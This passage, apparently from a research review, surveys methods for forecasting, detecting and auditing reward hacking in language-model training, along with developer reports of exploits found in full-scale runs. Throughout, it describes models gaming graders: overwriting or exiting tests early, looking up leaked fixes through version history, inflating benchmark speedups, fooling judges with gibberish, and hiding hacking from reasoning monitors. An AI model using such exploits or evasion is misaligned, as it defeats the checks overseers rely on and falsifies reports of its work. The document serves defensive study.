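Δ_new = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

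where η is the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch. The term with b allows a rewarded hack on one prompt to start a rise on another where training has not yet changed anything. The term with A makes an existing rise grow or shrink. Deng and colleagues fitted the numbers behind A and b to real runs, by making the observed sequence of outcomes as probable as possible.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same recipe. They then forecast onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. The simulated median onset differed from the real one by 11.3 percent on average. The rank correlation between forecast and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean that SimHack had ordered the recipes perfectly.

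For comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others gave an error of 23.5 percent and a rank correlation of 0.67. SimHack did better, but this result reflects the large variation in onset between repeated runs as much as SimHack's accuracy, since five runs give only a rough estimate of the median.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. Most of its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the scoring assigned them all the same final step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9 percent for SimHack and 26.9 percent for the real runs.

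Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose between hand-designed prompt orders. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with the four orders they selected than with four simpler orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before onset.

The savings in computation are substantial. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. That figure excludes the computation needed to measure the starting probabilities. For the overwriting loophole, the team sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers. That is about twenty times the roughly 50,000 rollouts that an average training run of the larger model generates at the default settings, and few audits would sample the starting policy so heavily.

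Even a sample of that size can miss a rare hack on a given prompt. When no hack appears, SimHack substitutes a small positive probability, because its logits cannot represent a probability of zero. A forecast for a very rare exploit would then depend partly on that assumed probability.

A more basic limit is that SimHack needs reference runs from the same environment and prompt pool in which hacking has already occurred and every hack is labelled. A developer with ten such runs knows about the flaw and could try to repair it. Deng and colleagues reply that repairs can lag behind detection in complex environments, so it helps to choose a recipe that delays the damage. Their method addresses that problem, not the separate one of discovering a flaw in an environment that appears sound.

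### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that directly measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes around a million answers. Importance sampling is a standard way to reduce that number. The tester samples from a modified model that produces the event more often, then corrects the estimate for the modification.

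Suppose that the original model writes a certain exploit once in a million answers and the modified model once in a hundred. Each sighting in the modified model's output then counts as only one ten-thousandth of a sighting. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain about ten exploits, with a total weight of 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct one in a million. In general, the estimate from m samples is

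(1/m) × Σ Eᵢ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if sample i contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of producing the text yᵢ, and q is the modified model's.

EleutherAI applied this to models that reason in writing before they answer, in a technique it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the donor, on programming problems paired with solutions that exploited the grader, with no reasoning in between. The donor then solved problems with reasoning, and the original model continued from the first few words of that reasoning. Here yᵢ is the donor's opening passage, and Eᵢ records whether the original model's continuation ended in an exploit.

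Because the reasoning itself was not fine-tuned, the donor's openings should resemble what the original model would write. They resembled it more closely than openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Ten-word openings from the donor led to exploits 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude's.

EleutherAI tested the estimates on a model that was gradually learning to exploit graders, and compared them with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

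| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They were also unstable, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. The same instability in the weights produced the late estimates above 100 percent, which are impossible as probabilities.

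The formula is correct on average, but an estimate from a finite sample can be badly wrong. If the donor almost never writes the openings that usually lead to the original model's exploits, most samples contain only the unusual exploits, and the estimate is far too low. Very occasionally, a sample includes one of the usual openings, which then gets an enormous weight. EleutherAI based its early estimates on between one and ten successful exploits.

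In this case, the donor tended to write about exploiting the grader from the start, so its openings were a poor match for the original model's early exploits, which mostly looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the exploits had no such word in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 16.7 percent, and the first such word typically appeared 41 percent of the way through the reasoning. The estimates improved as the model's exploits became deliberate, but by then ordinary sampling could find them easily.

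Four of the ten exploit types tested did not appear in ordinary samples until checkpoint 25. They were among the more complicated ones, such as inspecting the running program's memory for the expected answer. Good estimates would be most valuable for late exploits like these. At checkpoint 25, the estimate for the four types together was 0.08 percent, encouragingly close to the measured rate of 0.10 percent. But the estimates at the three earlier checkpoints, which ranged from less than one in 100 billion to about one in 14,000, have no measured rate to be checked against. These earlier estimates were also only slightly lower than those for types that did appear early, so they were little help in predicting which exploits would appear late.

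Angell, Singhal and colleagues had more success with importance sampling, on a different kind of event, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They estimated how often models answer harmful requests by altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and they tuned the alteration to keep the importance weights stable. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and across their tests they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

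Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They used small models and events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the presence of a particular token. For the rarest events, the range containing 95 percent of repeated estimates still extended to errors of about a factor of 16.

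Long agent rollouts would be harder than either of these cases. Yang and colleagues explain that a sample's weight is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply as the text gets longer. Their method also requires defining the event precisely before the search begins.

EleutherAI made better predictions from the trend in its estimates than from their level. It fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the model would later use an exploit type in more than 10 percent of attempts. With the second of two cut-offs, around checkpoint 14, the slope separated the six types that passed this threshold from ten cases that did not, without error.

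EleutherAI acknowledges that the task was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models it had trained on unrelated material and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the slope mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit graders from models that were not.

That model also learned by imitation. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on examples of some types of exploit and tested it on others. It chose fine-tuning partly because it was cheaper than reinforcement learning and gave a smoother learning curve. EleutherAI's earlier attempts with reinforcement learning had mostly failed to produce hacking. Fine-tuning supplies exploits at every step, however rarely the model would produce them itself. In reinforcement learning, an exploit has to occur before training can strengthen it, so a rising trend seen under fine-tuning may not appear.

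### Asking the model about the grader

A policy may have learned how to fool its grader before it regularly does so. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether this knowledge gives advance warning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The grader had the same three flaws as in the experiments with artificial documents. A complete set of tests, not used in the reward, showed which solutions worked.

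At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of problems and solutions. For each solution, they asked whether it solved the problem, whether a limited grader would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass despite failing the task. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of known hacks on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

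The ability to judge correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict the grader's verdict at step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25 percent at step 164. The combined warning score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, but the researchers chose 0.35 to describe the curve and had not set it in advance.

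The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could show. Among checkpoints where less than 5 percent of rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with a low score and 37 percent for those with a high score. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts but had a low score reached only 25 percent, less than the high-scoring checkpoints that had started below 5 percent.

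A model can understand an exploit without being inclined to use it. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest warning score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. The score can also stay high after hacking declines. When Beigi and colleagues took a policy that hacked in 40 percent of rollouts and switched its reward to the complete tests, the rate fell to 3 percent but the score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and hacking returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A policy repaired this way may therefore exploit a similar flaw in a later environment much sooner than its current behaviour suggests.

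Questioning the policy reveals more than reading its reasoning does, since about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked were missing from what it wrote while solving problems. But the questions also help the policy, because they present a finished hack and ask how it might pass a limited grader. They test whether the policy can explain a given exploit, which is easier than finding one.

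The researchers also looked for this knowledge in the model's internal activations, where signals of it appeared a few steps earlier than in the replies. However, they derived the directions from activations at step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer training on a new environment for the first time would have no such late checkpoint. The directions worked nearly as well on families of exploits left out when deriving them, so a developer might be able to reuse directions from an older run, but no one has tested this beyond the three flaws of this one environment.

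Unlike exposure and SimHack, this method cannot replace an audit before training. An honest policy scored about 0.15, a level at which sustained hacking was still more than 60 steps away. Developers get the warning during the run, if they keep repeating the test.

### The need for a known exploit

All four methods were tested mainly on flaws that the policy could reach from its first rollouts. An exploit that requires a finished build would have almost no exposure at the start, and its exposure might grow just from the policy learning the intended task. Measuring exposure again at later checkpoints could detect that growth, but Lyu and colleagues measured it only on the starting policy.

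These methods also require someone to know the exploit already, or at least be able to recognise it. Lyu and colleagues gave judges 14 known kinds of answer and wrote a detector for each. Deng and colleagues labelled hacks in the runs that SimHack learned from. EleutherAI fine-tuned its donor on worked examples of the exploits whose probability it wanted to estimate, and Beigi and colleagues asked about solutions they already knew were hacks. Such methods can help a developer decide which flaws on a list to repair first, but they don't estimate the probability of a flaw that is missing from the list.

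In each experiment, the researchers could also check the policy's work with a better grader than the one that gave the reward, such as a complete set of tests or a rule that compares whole numbers. This let them notice even an unlisted exploit once it occurred, because the solution would pass the reward grader and fail the better one. Ordinary training lacks this advantage, because a developer who had a better grader would use it for training.

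## Searching for exploits before training, compared with what training found

The forecasting methods above start from known exploits. A developer can also search harder for unknown ones, with stronger attackers, more rounds of attack, or an attacker trained for the purpose. The best test of such a search would be to search thoroughly, then train at full scale and count the exploits that training still found. Xiaomi came close to this with the MiMo-V2.6 models, which it described in October 2026.

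### How Xiaomi screened its environments

*MiMo-V2.6* covers two models, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Coding made up 68 percent of the training tasks, and Xiaomi put most of its screening effort there.

Xiaomi first had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent then received the attempts with their full logs, the task description, the tests and a reference solution. It wrote down what a correct solution required, judged each attempt against that, and compared its verdict with the reward. A passing solution judged wrong suggested that the tests missed something, and a failing solution judged right suggested that they were too strict or had not run properly. Xiaomi also searched the logs for shortcuts.

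Four rollouts per task are too few to catch rare exploits reliably. If the agent exploits a task's flaw in 5 percent of rollouts, there is an 81 percent chance that none of the four will show it. An exploit that works on thousands of tasks would still show up somewhere, but one that works on only a single task probably would not.

The next stage removed leaked solutions. Many of the tasks came from public software projects whose maintainers had already fixed the bugs, and in early experiments the model often looked up the fix. When asked to repair the testing tool pytest, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it downloaded the project's current version. Xiaomi cut off network access to such fixes and deleted all later changes from each project's version history. It also removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files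 and caches, including caches outside the project folder. Some of these could contain the answer because the environment had been built with the reference solution applied.

Finally, Xiaomi ran a dedicated hack agent on the cleaned environments. The agent received examples of known exploits and also looked for new ones. It found many exploits that Xiaomi had neither seen in its earlier training nor closed in its cleanup. Xiaomi closed them and ran the agent again, and further rounds kept exposing more weaknesses. The process ended only when the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

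An adversarial search can therefore find exploits that training has not yet found. The remaining question is how many it leaves behind.

### What the 2 percent figure means

In the final run, each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts. Xiaomi continued to audit rollouts throughout, because the changing policy might discover shortcuts that the screening had missed. A grading agent also compared the rollouts in each group on all coding tasks except a subset with high pass rates. If it confirmed that a rollout depended on an outside or leaked answer, it set that rollout's reward to zero before the advantages were computed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout the run for both models.

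This is good evidence that no exploit the grading agent could recognise took over, but weak evidence that the environments were clean. Two percent of 25,088 rollouts is about 500 per step, or 15,000 over the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline of the run. Unless the grading agent was mistaken, each confirmed hack used an opening that the hack agent had failed to find in its last round. But Xiaomi does not report how many of these hacks used new routes, or when each route first appeared. A known trick that still worked in one badly cleaned environment would count the same as a completely new one.

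Giving confirmed hacks zero reward makes the figure harder to interpret, because training then tends to suppress them. The share of hacks would stay low whether the screening had removed nearly every flaw or had missed many that the grading agent then caught. Only a run with the screening but without the correction could distinguish these cases, and Xiaomi does not report one. Such a run would be expensive, because reinforcement learning for Pro cost $2.6 million. Grading accounted for 12.7 percent of that, about $330,000, which also covered ranking solutions by quality.

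The count also depends on what qualifies as a hack. Separate audits found that policies trained with the grading agent made smaller and more precise changes, while those trained without it increasingly tried to get past the tests by hiding errors, relaxing validation and changing configuration settings specific to the evaluation. These workarounds can exploit incomplete tests without any leaked answer, so a rollout could contain them and not be counted in the 2 percent.

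### How far to trust an attacker that finds nothing

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked and repaired graders, much as Zeng and colleagues did, using Gemini 3 Flash for both roles. They then ran a check that Xiaomi's account lacks, testing the repaired graders against stronger models that had taken no part in the process. These models attacked either unaided or with instructions to reproduce exploits that other teams had published.

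| Graders | Later attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, unaided | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unaided | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench tasks involve writing fast programs for graphics chips. They share one grader, so a repair to one task protects the rest. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, and many flaws survived there. Some of the attack-and-repair loops on Terminal Bench may have stopped because they reached the ten-round limit, not because the attacker had failed. A large training collection with tasks from many sources is probably more like Terminal Bench.

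The rounds are repeated partly because a task often has several separate flaws. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process, and others replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking any one of these leaves the other two available.

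Access to the grader's code also changes which exploits an attacker finds. KernelBench computes speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submitted program's. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers with access to the code found this exploit twice, while those without access did not find it in 49 attempts, although they could in principle have guessed it.

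If 49 attempts to find an exploit all fail, the success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. A policy in training usually cannot read the grader either, but it makes far more than 49 attempts.

### Altering wrong answers automatically

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to graders of arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs. The fuzzer uses templates to generate wrong answers, for example by stating the right number early in the text and a different one at the end. A permissive grader and a strict grader then check each answer. An answer that only the permissive grader accepts is a likely exploit, and the fuzzer alters it further to look for related ones.

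Ray planted the flaws in the permissive graders, so their error rates show little about real graders. The arithmetic grader accepted 83 percent of wrong answers. Tests on existing open-source checkers are more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could parse only 76 percent of all the answers, compared with 90 percent for Math-Verify. A third tool rejected all 80 bad tool calls only because it could not parse any of them, so someone who looked only at false positives would have thought it was the most secure of the three.

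Fuzzing can reach answers that the policy almost never writes. A policy may have to produce tens of thousands of answers before it writes a lone brace, while a template produces one immediately. Fuzzing also takes little computation, and Ray needed no GPUs. It mainly requires human work, because someone has to write the templates and a strict grader to compare against. Fuzzing doesn't estimate how likely a policy is to use an exploit, and Ray acknowledges that fixed templates do not cover everything a trained policy might write. The method also suits single answers better than long tasks, where an exploit may need dozens of actions.

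### Training an attacker

Reinforcement learning can itself serve as the search for exploits. *Gaia2* reports that training revealed that strings of complex code could fool the judging model. Adding a general check on the style of the answer prevented further hacking in follow-up runs.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a model specifically to find exploits. Their grader is a reward model, a language model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. Their attacker, the Hacker, starts as a copy of the model that will later become the policy. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. If R is the reward model's score, the Hacker learns to maximise

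R + λ log A

minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The weight λ sets how much the Hacker gains by avoiding detection. When the Auditor is certain that an answer is genuine, log A is zero, and it falls steeply as the Auditor becomes suspicious. The two networks train in turns, so an exploit that the Auditor has learned to recognise stops paying, and the Hacker has to look for another.

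Sampling without training produces an exploit only at its starting frequency. Training the Hacker makes rewarded exploits more common, so one that appears a few times early on can become frequent enough to notice. The search will still miss an exploit that the Hacker never samples, or one that needs more training steps to become common than the Hacker gets.

Beigi and colleagues also tested how much such a search helps later training. They retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits and then trained new policies against it. They compared this with keeping the reward model unchanged and using the Auditor throughout training to lower the reward for suspicious answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

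| Model | Gaming of coding tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% |
| Trained with no defence | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Trained on the repaired reward model | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| Trained with the Auditor | 18.4% | 36.4% |

The repair removed just under half of the rise in test gaming and about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues think that a policy can eventually learn to get around a single repair, while the Auditor keeps working as the policy changes. That is plausible, but they do not show that the remaining exploits were new, and the retrained reward model may have learned to reject only some of the old ones.

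An attacker trained to earn reward may also learn to do the task well. When Beigi and colleagues multiplied the reward by A instead of adding its logarithm, the Hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because good honest answers also scored highly.

Training took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At Xiaomi's scale, training an attacker as large as Pro for as long as Pro was trained would roughly double the $2.6 million bill. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations. A test script has no activations, so a developer of coding environments would need another way to tell exploits from honest successes.

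### Starting the search from late situations

The searches described so far start at the beginning of a task, so they are poor at finding flaws that agents reach only after a long stretch of legitimate work. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent rollouts, and the agents typically did legitimate work before exploiting anything. Scanning the initial environment misses such exploits, as does checking the final answer.

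Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, solved a similar problem in video games and robotics. Ordinary exploration rarely gets far because random actions along the way throw the agent off course. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, restores the simulator to that point, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf. A standard algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore reliably found a way to do the task for each of the four shelves in about a fiftieth as many frames.

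The program that does not compile, from the first section, shows how much an audit could gain by restarting from a saved state. The starting policy finishes the build in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and tampers with the results file in 1 of 20 of those. An auditor who runs every rollout from the beginning needs about 60,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing the exploit, compared with 59 continuations from one saved finished build.

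The necessary tools exist, although their developers built them for training. On software tasks, *SPROUT* (2026) saves only the changes to an agent's files after each turn, and a new attempt can branch off from any completed turn. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running processes, including a browser's memory, for agents that operate graphical interfaces. According to the paper, its checks cannot prove that a restored environment is identical to the original, especially when outside services are involved. If the exploit is a single action, an auditor may be able to estimate how often the policy tampers without restoring anything, by showing it the saved history and sampling its next action. Xiaomi already samples single turns from saved histories, but for a later stage of training, not for audits.

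One objection is that the auditor must already know which situations matter. Go-Explore has a milder form of this problem because it needs a rule for deciding which situations count as new. For Atari games, comparing shrunken images of the screen worked well. But when Ecoffet and colleagues instead used hand-picked features, such as the room number and the keys the player held, the average final score in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from about 44,000 to 1.7 million. Software has no obvious counterpart to the shrunken image, since two copies of a project may differ in thousands of files when the grader relies on only one of them.

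An auditor who branched from every turn wouldn't have to choose where to branch, but would need too many continuations. Running 59 from each turn of a 100-turn rollout would take 5,900 for one task. To narrow this down, the auditor could read the grader, list every file and process it relies on, and restart from the points where each first appears. *SPROUT* has the model read its own failed attempts and choose where to branch, and an attacking model could do the same.

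Testers also have to reach the late situation before they can search it for exploits. A reference solution or a stronger model can supply a finished build, but not the situations that arise from the policy's own mistakes, such as the accidentally deleted documents described earlier. A policy that inherits another model's work may also behave differently than it would after doing that work itself, in which case the measured rate of tampering is only a rough guide to what will happen in training.

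### Flaws that probes find and training does not use

A search can also find serious flaws that the policy never exploits. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Rules checked each answer, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. This judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in one run and, in another, a version they had fine-tuned to judge more accurately.

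The fine-tuned judge's rewards rose sharply after about 450 training iterations, while GPT-4o's rewards for the same answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. With the original judge, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout.

The team then tested both judges with worthless answers to 471 problems. The original judge accepted 24 percent of the empty symbols and 21 percent of the gibberish, while the fine-tuned judge accepted 30 percent and 11 percent, respectively. The policy had therefore learned to use gibberish against the fine-tuned judge, which accepted it less often than the original judge did.

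Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues, who used the same two judges to compare a more and a less accurate one, offer an explanation based on how often a policy produces answers that fool the judge. They found that a judge can accept some strings far more often than others of the same type, and that a policy learns particular strings. The original judge accepted the string "{" far less often than the fine-tuned judge did. Lyu and colleagues had already fine-tuned their policy to produce such answers occasionally, and in one run it still learned to exploit the original judge. The probes had found a real flaw, but the policy in the first experiment had too rarely produced the answers needed to benefit from it.

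In another case, the policy earned reward from a flaw throughout training but did not exploit it more over time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a larger set of about 105. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted where wrong programs would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

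Yet the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. On new tasks, the models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on average. Most of the wrong programs were ordinary attempts with bugs that three tests missed. Such a bug helps on only one task, so rewarding it probably does little to encourage behaviour that would earn reward on other tasks. Overwriting the test function, by contrast, worked on every problem in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find a more general exploit in the same tests.

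A developer could repair every flaw, even those a policy is unlikely to use, but repairs can also make a grader reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues normally had a model attempt each task honestly after every repair, to confirm that good solutions still passed. On KernelBench, they saved time by running only the reference solution. The model making the repairs blocked the exploits but also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code for graphics chips. The check did not detect this because the reference solution never compiled code that way.

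## What developers report from full-scale training runs

Xiaomi's figures show that training can keep revealing exploits after an adversarial search has found none, but they don't show when each exploit first appeared. Other developers give a few dates, but most are for when someone noticed an exploit, which may be long after the policy began using it.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

The fullest public account is Anthropic's, published in August 2026 after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, which had a tendency to reward hack that the company "did not detect until late in training". Anthropic started building tools to monitor what models learn in reinforcement learning with that same model, beginning with a handful of classifiers. It may therefore have found the hacking late because it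 was measuring little earlier in the run. The model also left some known flaws in its environments unexploited.

In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed two odd habits. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Some other environments did mention one in the prompt, and Anthropic believes the habit spread from there. The model also kept piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the environments to keep it from coming back.

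If that checkpoint had neither habit, both became established within three days. Neither required a skill learned in those days, because a language model can address a comment to a reviewer or add a caveat in its first rollout. The reviewer notes are a real case of spillover from one task to another, and the rollback is good evidence that behaviour a model can already produce can spread quickly in a production run. However, the rollback provides little evidence about flaws that a policy can reach only after training.

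It is also uncertain how clean the checkpoint was, because a sample of its rollouts could easily have missed a rare habit. Anthropic could have learned more by repeating the three days with the original environments to see whether the habits returned at the same point, but it had an obvious reason to fix the environments first.

Returning to a checkpoint removes whatever the policy has learned about an exploit since then, but it also discards three days of legitimate progress. If developers instead repair the grader and continue training, the policy may retain the exploit and quickly resume using it if the flaw returns, as Beigi and colleagues found.

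By spring, Anthropic had an automated review of all environments before and during training runs, but teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to decide each flagged case. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, had the owners of environments test and fix them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before another training run could use it. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

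Those environments were already in the training mix. A month of concentrated checking found so many problems that the earlier checks seem to have been too weak or too slow, which also suggests that many of the flaws could have been found without a more skilled policy. It is unclear how many, because Anthropic gives no separate figure for reward hacking and does not say how many flags came from inspecting the environments and how many from rollouts from earlier training.

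### Exploits at other developers

Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that exploits spread across coding tasks while the company was training a reasoning model. One exploit ended the program early, so the remaining tests never ran. A trick that works on many tasks gets reinforcement from all of them, as the overwriting loophole did in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Ending the program early also takes only a line of code, so a policy hardly needs long training before it can write that line.

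Google's account of its Gemini 4 Argon model is less specific. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) mention rare cases in which the model tried to game its grading during training. These cases could be rare because an exploit worked on only a few tasks, or because developers caught it while it was still becoming more frequent. Without the rate at successive training steps, nobody outside Google can tell whether the attempts began early or late.

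Teams that train models to repair software have often reported an exploit in which the policy looks up the published fix, though they noticed it at very different times. *One to More, More to One* describes an audit of pilot rollouts, made before the developers restricted what agents could access. The agents were already searching the full version history, reading code from after the bug was fixed, connecting to the original project's repository and looking for the fix on public hosting sites.

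*Maco-RL* reports the same behaviour in early training and in tests on standard benchmarks. On a task from the web framework Django, the model used a single Git command to display the fix, changed the function to match and checked the result. On another benchmark, it recovered the missing code from a parallel source folder and then dealt with the resulting import errors. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents found the fix in the version history or downloaded the original source code "during training", but does not specify when this began. In response, the developers disabled Git commands and hid the history folder.

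The Qwen team, by contrast, saw known shortcuts become more common late in its run. Slow reinforcement is a more likely cause than growing skill, given the pilot rollouts in other projects. However, the projects also used different models, with different access to outside information.

### Other reasons for a late discovery

Anthropic found cases in which its monitors flagged a flawed environment but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. In these cases, using the environment's removal date to estimate when the problem began would give too late a date.

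Dismissing such flags can be reasonable at the time. Suppose a run produces 25,000 rollouts per step and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones, or about 25 per step. An exploit that appears in 0.001 percent of rollouts adds one real case every four steps on average. Even if the monitor catches every case, only about 1 flag in 100 is genuine, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right about 99 percent of the time. Once the exploit reaches 1 percent of rollouts, it produces 250 genuine flags per step, ten for every false alarm, and becomes hard to overlook. Anthropic's reviewers were judging whole environments, so their numbers would differ, but they also had to pick out real problems from a stream of flags. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

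A monitor may also detect a larger share of exploits as training changes the policy. At checkpoint 15 of EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the model exploited the grader in 0.45 percent of attempts, and its reasoning contained a word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in 37.5 percent of those exploits. A monitor that searched for such words would therefore have detected exploits in about 0.17 percent of attempts. By checkpoint 44, the model exploited the grader in 6.6 percent of attempts, its reasoning contained such words in 83.3 percent of those exploits, and the monitor would have detected exploits in 5.5 percent of attempts. The true rate grew about 15-fold and the detected rate about 33-fold, so the monitor would have made the rise look later and steeper than it was.

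Training that puts pressure on the reasoning itself can cause the opposite error, in which the reasoning understates the hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis of this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that was not part of any production model, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common during training, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

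If hacks rose by 26 percent, a monitor that caught only the ones the model mentioned would have recorded a fall of about 10 percent. A developer who then switched to a monitor that examines the solutions would see a sudden jump and could easily mistake it for a new exploit. This is a practical concern because Anthropic discovered this year that a fraction of its own runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning.

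Developers can also have evidence of a problem without noticing it. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. These were security tests, and no grader was at fault, but they show that a developer may not discover an incident until about seven months after it happens.

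Finally, an exploit may appear late because the policy did not encounter the flawed task earlier, even if the starting policy would have used the exploit at once. Developers who schedule easy problems before hard ones, as in some of Deng and colleagues' recipes, may not show the policy a particular problem until hundreds of steps into a run. Repairing an environment partway through a run can also introduce a new flaw.

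### What it would take to tell the explanations apart

A developer who finds an exploit at step 800 usually still has the starting model and may have kept the rollouts from the first steps. The developer could rule out most of the wrong explanations for its late appearance by measuring how often the starting model uses the exploit, finding when it was first used in training, and re-scanning early rollouts with the detector that eventually found it.

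| Explanation | What the starting policy does | What a re-scan of early rollouts finds |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw was out of reach | Rarely gets to the flaw, but may exploit it when started there | Few rollouts that reach the flaw, and so few exploits |
| The behaviour was rare and training reinforced it | Can reach the flaw but seldom uses it | Scattered exploits from early on, then steady growth |
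| The habit came from another task | Seldom uses the exploit on this task | Growth on the other task first |
| The detector was weak | May already use the exploit often | Many exploits that nobody had noticed |
| A reviewer dismissed the warning | May already use the exploit often | Exploits that already carry a flag |
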